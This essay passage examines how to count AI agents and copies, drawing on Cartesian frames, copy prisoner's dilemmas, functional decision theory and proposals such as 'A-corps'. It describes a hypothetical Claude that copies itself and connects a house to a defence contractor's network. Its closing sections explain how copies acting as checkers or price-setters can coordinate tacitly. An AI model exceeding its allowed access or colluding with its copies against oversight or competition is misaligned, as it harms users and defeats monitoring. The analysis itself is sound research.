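To tell the copies apart, we need something they don't share. Suppose each copy has its own random bit, stored in two places in its memory. If we know the file, dividing copy 1 from copy 2 still gives zero bits, but dividing the first place in both copies from the second place in both gives 2 bits. The statistics now support counting one agent per machine, but only because of the private bits.

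We can calculate Critch's infiltration measure without the file, because it treats the system's present inside as known. If you know the whole program in copy 1 and the signal it has received, looking at copy 2 won't help you predict what copy 1 does next, so infiltration is zero and there are two systems. But his definition requires that any inside can occur with any outside, so it must be possible for the two computers to hold different programs. That is reasonable for real computers, since a fault could change one of the copies, but stipulating that the copies are exact rules it out.

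### A prisoner's dilemma between exact copies

Cartesian frames have the same difficulty, which is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does.

With one player as the agent and the other as the environment, the frame is:

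| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | cc | cd |
| Defect | dc | dd |

If both players are exact copies of a program without randomness and receive the same input, they always make the same move, so cd and dc aren't possible worlds. But a frame needs a possible world for every pairing of a row with a column, so the frame doesn't exist.

A frame with one shared choice does exist:

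| | Only environment |
| --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | cc |
| Both defect | dd |

Its agent controls whether both copies cooperate, and the comparison is now between 3 points each and 1 point each.

The frame has a second row because the modeller treats the program's output as still open. A program without randomness makes only one move, so for someone who has worked out what it does, the frame should have only one row. For them, the agent controls nothing, like the flame whose behaviour followed from its fuel and oxidizer. Similarly, the copies' outputs shared a bit only for someone who didn't know the program.

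### Copies as a team

Garrabrant has an operation, the tensor, that combines two agents into a team. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* illustrates it with an AI supervisor that controls a mining robot and a drilling robot at the same time. For frames C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆), the tensor is

C ⊗ D = (A × B, hom(C, D\*), ⋄)

The team's options, A × B, are all the pairs of options its members have. D\* is the frame D with agent and environment swapped, and hom(C, D\*) is the set of morphisms from C to D\*. Each morphism is a pair of functions, g from A to F and h from B to E, such that

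b ⋆ g(a) = a · h(b) for every a and b

The two agents, Alice and Bob, are each part of the other's environment. The function g gives the environment Bob faces when Alice chooses a, and h gives the environment Alice faces when Bob chooses b. The condition requires both descriptions to lead to the same world, which the operation ⋄ then returns.

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player's environment is the other's move, so only one pair of functions qualifies. The team of Alice and Bob has a frame with one column and four rows (cc, cd, dc and dd), so together they can pick any outcome.

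Suppose we give each of two exact copies the frame with one shared choice, then combine the two frames. If copy 1 chooses "both cooperate" and copy 2 chooses "both defect", the resulting world has to be both cc and dd. No pair of functions satisfies the condition, so the combined frame has four rows and no columns. *Cartesian Frames Definitions* includes the smallest frame of this sort, which has one option and no environments. Two agents that each make the whole decision cannot form a team, so we cannot use the algebra to count a single choice twice.

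### Copies that receive different inputs

Bring back the red and green signals, and let each copy receive one before it moves. The program now has four policies:

| Policy | Both red | Copy 1 red, copy 2 green | Copy 1 green, copy 2 red | Both green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | cc | cc | cc | cc |
| Always defect | dd | dd | dd | dd |
| Cooperate only on red | cc | cd | dc | dd |
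| Cooperate only on green | dd | dc | cd | cc |

If copy 1 always gets red and copy 2 always gets green, we can delete the other columns. The remaining column contains cc, dd, cd and dc, the same four worlds Alice and Bob could choose as a team. So exact copies can count as two agents if their inputs reliably differ.

If either copy can get either signal, there is still a team, but its members are the reply to red and the reply to green rather than the two machines. The machines can't move differently when both get red, whereas any reply to red can be combined with any reply to green. If each reply has its own frame, and the worlds record the signals as well as the moves, the tensor of the two frames is the table above, apart from some duplicate columns. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* gives the example of a football player whose partner is the rest of the team. Here, the partner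 of the reply to red is the reply to green, and each reply may be in use on one machine, both or neither.

A factored set gives the same result. If each world also includes the replies that neither copy used, there are 16 worlds and four factors: copy 1's signal, copy 2's signal, the reply to red and the reply to green. The histories of both copies' moves include both replies, so the moves aren't orthogonal, although the two replies are orthogonal to each other.

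The probabilities fit this too. If the replies are independent fair bits and each signal is a separate coin toss, the two moves share 0.5 bits of information for someone who knows the signals and 0.19 bits for someone who doesn't. These figures match those in the two-cell world because half the time both moves are the same reply.

### Copies that sometimes slip

Real copies can also differ by accident. Suppose both get the same input, but each has a one-in-ten chance of making the opposite of the program's move. Their moves then match 82% of the time and share 0.32 bits of information, like the lamp and the relay. All four combinations of moves are now possible, so we can fill in the two-by-two matrix, which makes the copies look like unrelated players who should both defect.

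A small amount of noise causes this large change, and a one-in-a-billion chance of a slip would have the same effect, because frames have no probabilities. You could instead keep the shared choice as the agent and put the slips in the environment. If you then add the probabilities back, choosing to cooperate earns an average of 2.89 points and choosing to defect earns 1.29. Both frames have the same four worlds, so to prefer the second, you have to know that the copies match because they run the same program.

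### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017) proposed a decision theory for such cases. Under functional decision theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a function and asks which output would have the best results everywhere that function runs. A program playing the prisoner's dilemma against its own copy therefore compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and cooperates. Causal decision theory, the main rival here, compares the effects of the agent's own action while holding the other copy's move fixed. It recommends defecting, on the grounds that the agent's action can't change what the other copy does. Defenders of functional decision theory reply that there is no separate second move to hold fixed, because both moves are the output of the same program.

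As Critch explains in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, an agent that reasons this way draws its boundary around every part of the world that runs the same function and considers all of it "itself", so two computers on different continents can be one agent.

Critch finds this promising but thinks it postpones the question of where the agent ends. Two identical or nearly identical algorithms still have to recognize, or decide, that they implement the same function. He argues that to do this they need boundaries that separate their inputs, outputs, internals and externals. These boundaries lie in the space of possible algorithms rather than in physical space.

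If a program reads the serial number of the machine it runs on, no two copies receive the same input. They are still running the same function on the same problem if the number is irrelevant, but a program could use it to decide which copy defects. The number is therefore irrelevant only if the program ignores it, and whether to ignore it is part of the choice.

Copies with different serial numbers can share a program without sharing an interest. Suppose one machine has an odd number and the other an even one, and each copy wants points only for its own machine. Before it reads the number, a copy expects 3 points from "always cooperate" and an average of 2.5 from "defect only if odd". After reading an odd number, it would get 5 from the second policy instead of 3. The copies are one agent when the policy is chosen, but arguably they are two once each knows which points are its own.

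### Informational organisms

Garrabrant thinks we should get used to agents that aren't located in one place. In *Boundaries vs Frames*, he calls genes, memes and algorithms "informational organisms", and treats a meme as a central example of something that is living but not physical. An ordinary organism also isn't confined to one place when its surroundings predict it. If someone predicts your choice by working through your reasoning, part of that reasoning happens outside your body. He sees much of decision theory as an attempt to extend concepts we understand for physical organisms to informational ones.

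He also predicts that informational organisms will become increasingly powerful relative to physical ones, so that dividing the world into them will give better predictions. He gives no evidence for this in the essay. The red and green signals support the more modest claim that the useful division can cut across machines. But we can't use them to answer Critch, because we had already decided what counted as red.

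### Trees, conversations and models

In *The Pando Problem* (2025), Jan Kulveit compares counting AI systems to counting organisms in Pando, a grove of around 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Each tree is an individual in a sense, because you can cut it down and leave the rest standing, but the whole grove is also one organism. Kulveit thinks individuality is at least as strange in AI systems. The individual could be a single conversation, a model, a series of models with the same name and a similar character, a character moved from one model to another, or even a loose collective of all the AIs that had similar training.

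Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a case in which the answer matters to a court. In 2030, a householder lets Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other systems, and one of the AIs involved connects the house to a defence contractor's network. The number of Claudes depends on what we count:

| What counts as one agent | Number of Claudes |
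| --- | --- |
| The weights | 1 |
| The hardware | as many as there are machines running the weights |
| The conversation or task | 18 |
| The character | 1, if all of them behave like the usual assistant |

The hardware is the least popular choice for what to count as the agent. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain that a single conversation may run in New York, then Texas, then California, while a single chip may process many conversations at once. Counting each chip as one agent would therefore divide one conversation among several agents and assign several unrelated conversations to the same agent.

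The philosopher David Chalmers also rejects the weights as the thing we talk to. A model in the abstract doesn't change during a conversation, and its behavior varies so much between contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires describes it. His paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to conversation-based memory threads. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* recounts his comparison of such an entity to an Amazon shopping cart, which also runs on hardware around the world.

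### What connects one step to the next

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything persists through a conversation, and he calls the apparent conversation partner an illusion. As Beckmann and Butlin present his argument, a model's successive steps share only the transcript and similar weights, which is too little to make them one mind.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that a language model also stores intermediate results as it processes each token, and that later steps draw on them. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 connections to earlier steps, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this stored information looks like a plan. When Claude was asked for a line to rhyme with "grab it", it represented "rabbit" before writing the line's first word, and this representation guided the words leading up to "rabbit".

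The size of these connections is weaker evidence than it seems. Beckmann and Butlin also report that when a conversation moves to a new server, the server usually rebuilds the stored results from the transcript, with only tiny numerical differences. So for someone who knows the weights and the transcript, the old stored results add almost nothing:

I(earlier internal states; later steps | weights, transcript) ≈ 0

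Birch's two ingredients are therefore nearly a Markov blanket between the conversation's past and its future. Beckmann and Butlin do show that the weights turn a short transcript into rich internal states, including plans. Whether that makes a persisting mind depends on what kind of connection matters, and more measurements of the stored results won't settle that.

Rebuilding also makes copying easy, because you can send the same transcript to two servers and let both continue. Beckmann and Butlin consider two readings of an ordinary move between servers. Either a new individual begins on each server, or there is one individual whose internal states the servers reconstruct from time to time. The second reading is hard to maintain after a fork, because the two continuations may receive different messages and end up disagreeing. Chalmers's threads have the same problem, since there are now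 two threads with the same beginning. If we count individuals by their private information, the continuations are not distinct at the moment of the fork, but gradually become so as each receives messages the other doesn't.

Chalmers disagrees with Beckmann and Butlin about conversations that switch models. Chalmers thinks the thread continues after the switch. Beckmann and Butlin point out that the new model can't use the old one's stored results and has to build its own. If the switch came after the words "His hunger", the new model might finish the line with "grew into a lifelong habit" without ever planning to use the word "rabbit", as the old model had. They conclude that the conversation probably involves one mind after another, though they allow that brain surgery could conceivably do something similar to a person.

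### Counting characters

A model's character can also change abruptly within a single conversation if a user jailbreaks it. Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two candidates based on personas, which are stable profiles of beliefs, values and traits. One ties the individual to a persona within a conversation, and the other to a persona that a model can adopt in many conversations.

Some evidence suggests that personas are more than passing roles. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to half of the test questions, though you wouldn't expect insecure code to affect most of them. Versions trained on secure code gave no harmful answers. Other researchers had three models play 275 roles and measured their internal activity. In one of the models, four directions in that activity accounted for 70% of the variation between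 roles. So it seems that training can shift a persona and that researchers can locate it. But if personas lie in a continuous space, you need to know where one ends and the next begins before you can count them, and the directions alone don't provide those boundaries.

*This Is So Claude!* (2026) recommends postponing the question of how many agents there are. Researchers would first test whether users track a character that lets them predict what an AI will do, and then look for what produces that character. On this view, the continuity of a character may matter even if whatever has that character doesn't continue. This approach suits someone who misses a familiar chatbot, but it is less useful to a court that must decide which of eighteen copies of Claude connected to the wrong network.

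### When the players are copies

Some plans for AI safety rely on AIs to compete with or check one another. *The Pando Problem* points out that the answers game theory gives depend on who the players are. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making your hands fence. You can easily stage a fight, but having a real one is hard because each player knows too much about the other.

If you ask an exact copy to check a program's answer, with the same input and no randomness, it will agree every time and you will learn nothing. Giving the checker different instructions would help, for the same reason that different signals allowed the copies to act as two agents. Kulveit also thinks that systems could coordinate without being exact copies if their training was similar enough, because each could treat its own likely choice as evidence of what the others will do.

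Arbel and colleagues propose a legal solution to the counting problem. They distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting AI agent with coherent goals that a court could usefully punish. Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It can own property and be sued, and it acts only through a secure digital certificate. Its human owners provide thin identity.

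Thick identity is supposed to develop over time. The AIs that manage an A-corp need its money and computing power for their own goals, so they have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly lose their resources and disappear, and those that remain behave like single agents. Under this proposal, nobody has to decide in advance which copies are one agent. But it relies on competition to eliminate badly organized A-corps, and one of these could do a lot of damage before it ran out of money.

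Exact copies could also weaken that competition. Suppose two legally separate A-corps sell the same product and use copies of the same AI program to set prices. If both copies receive the same market data, they will always set the same price, so the two companies effectively make one pricing decision. Neither can undercut the other, because both would cut their prices together, so each can keep its price high without sending the other a message.
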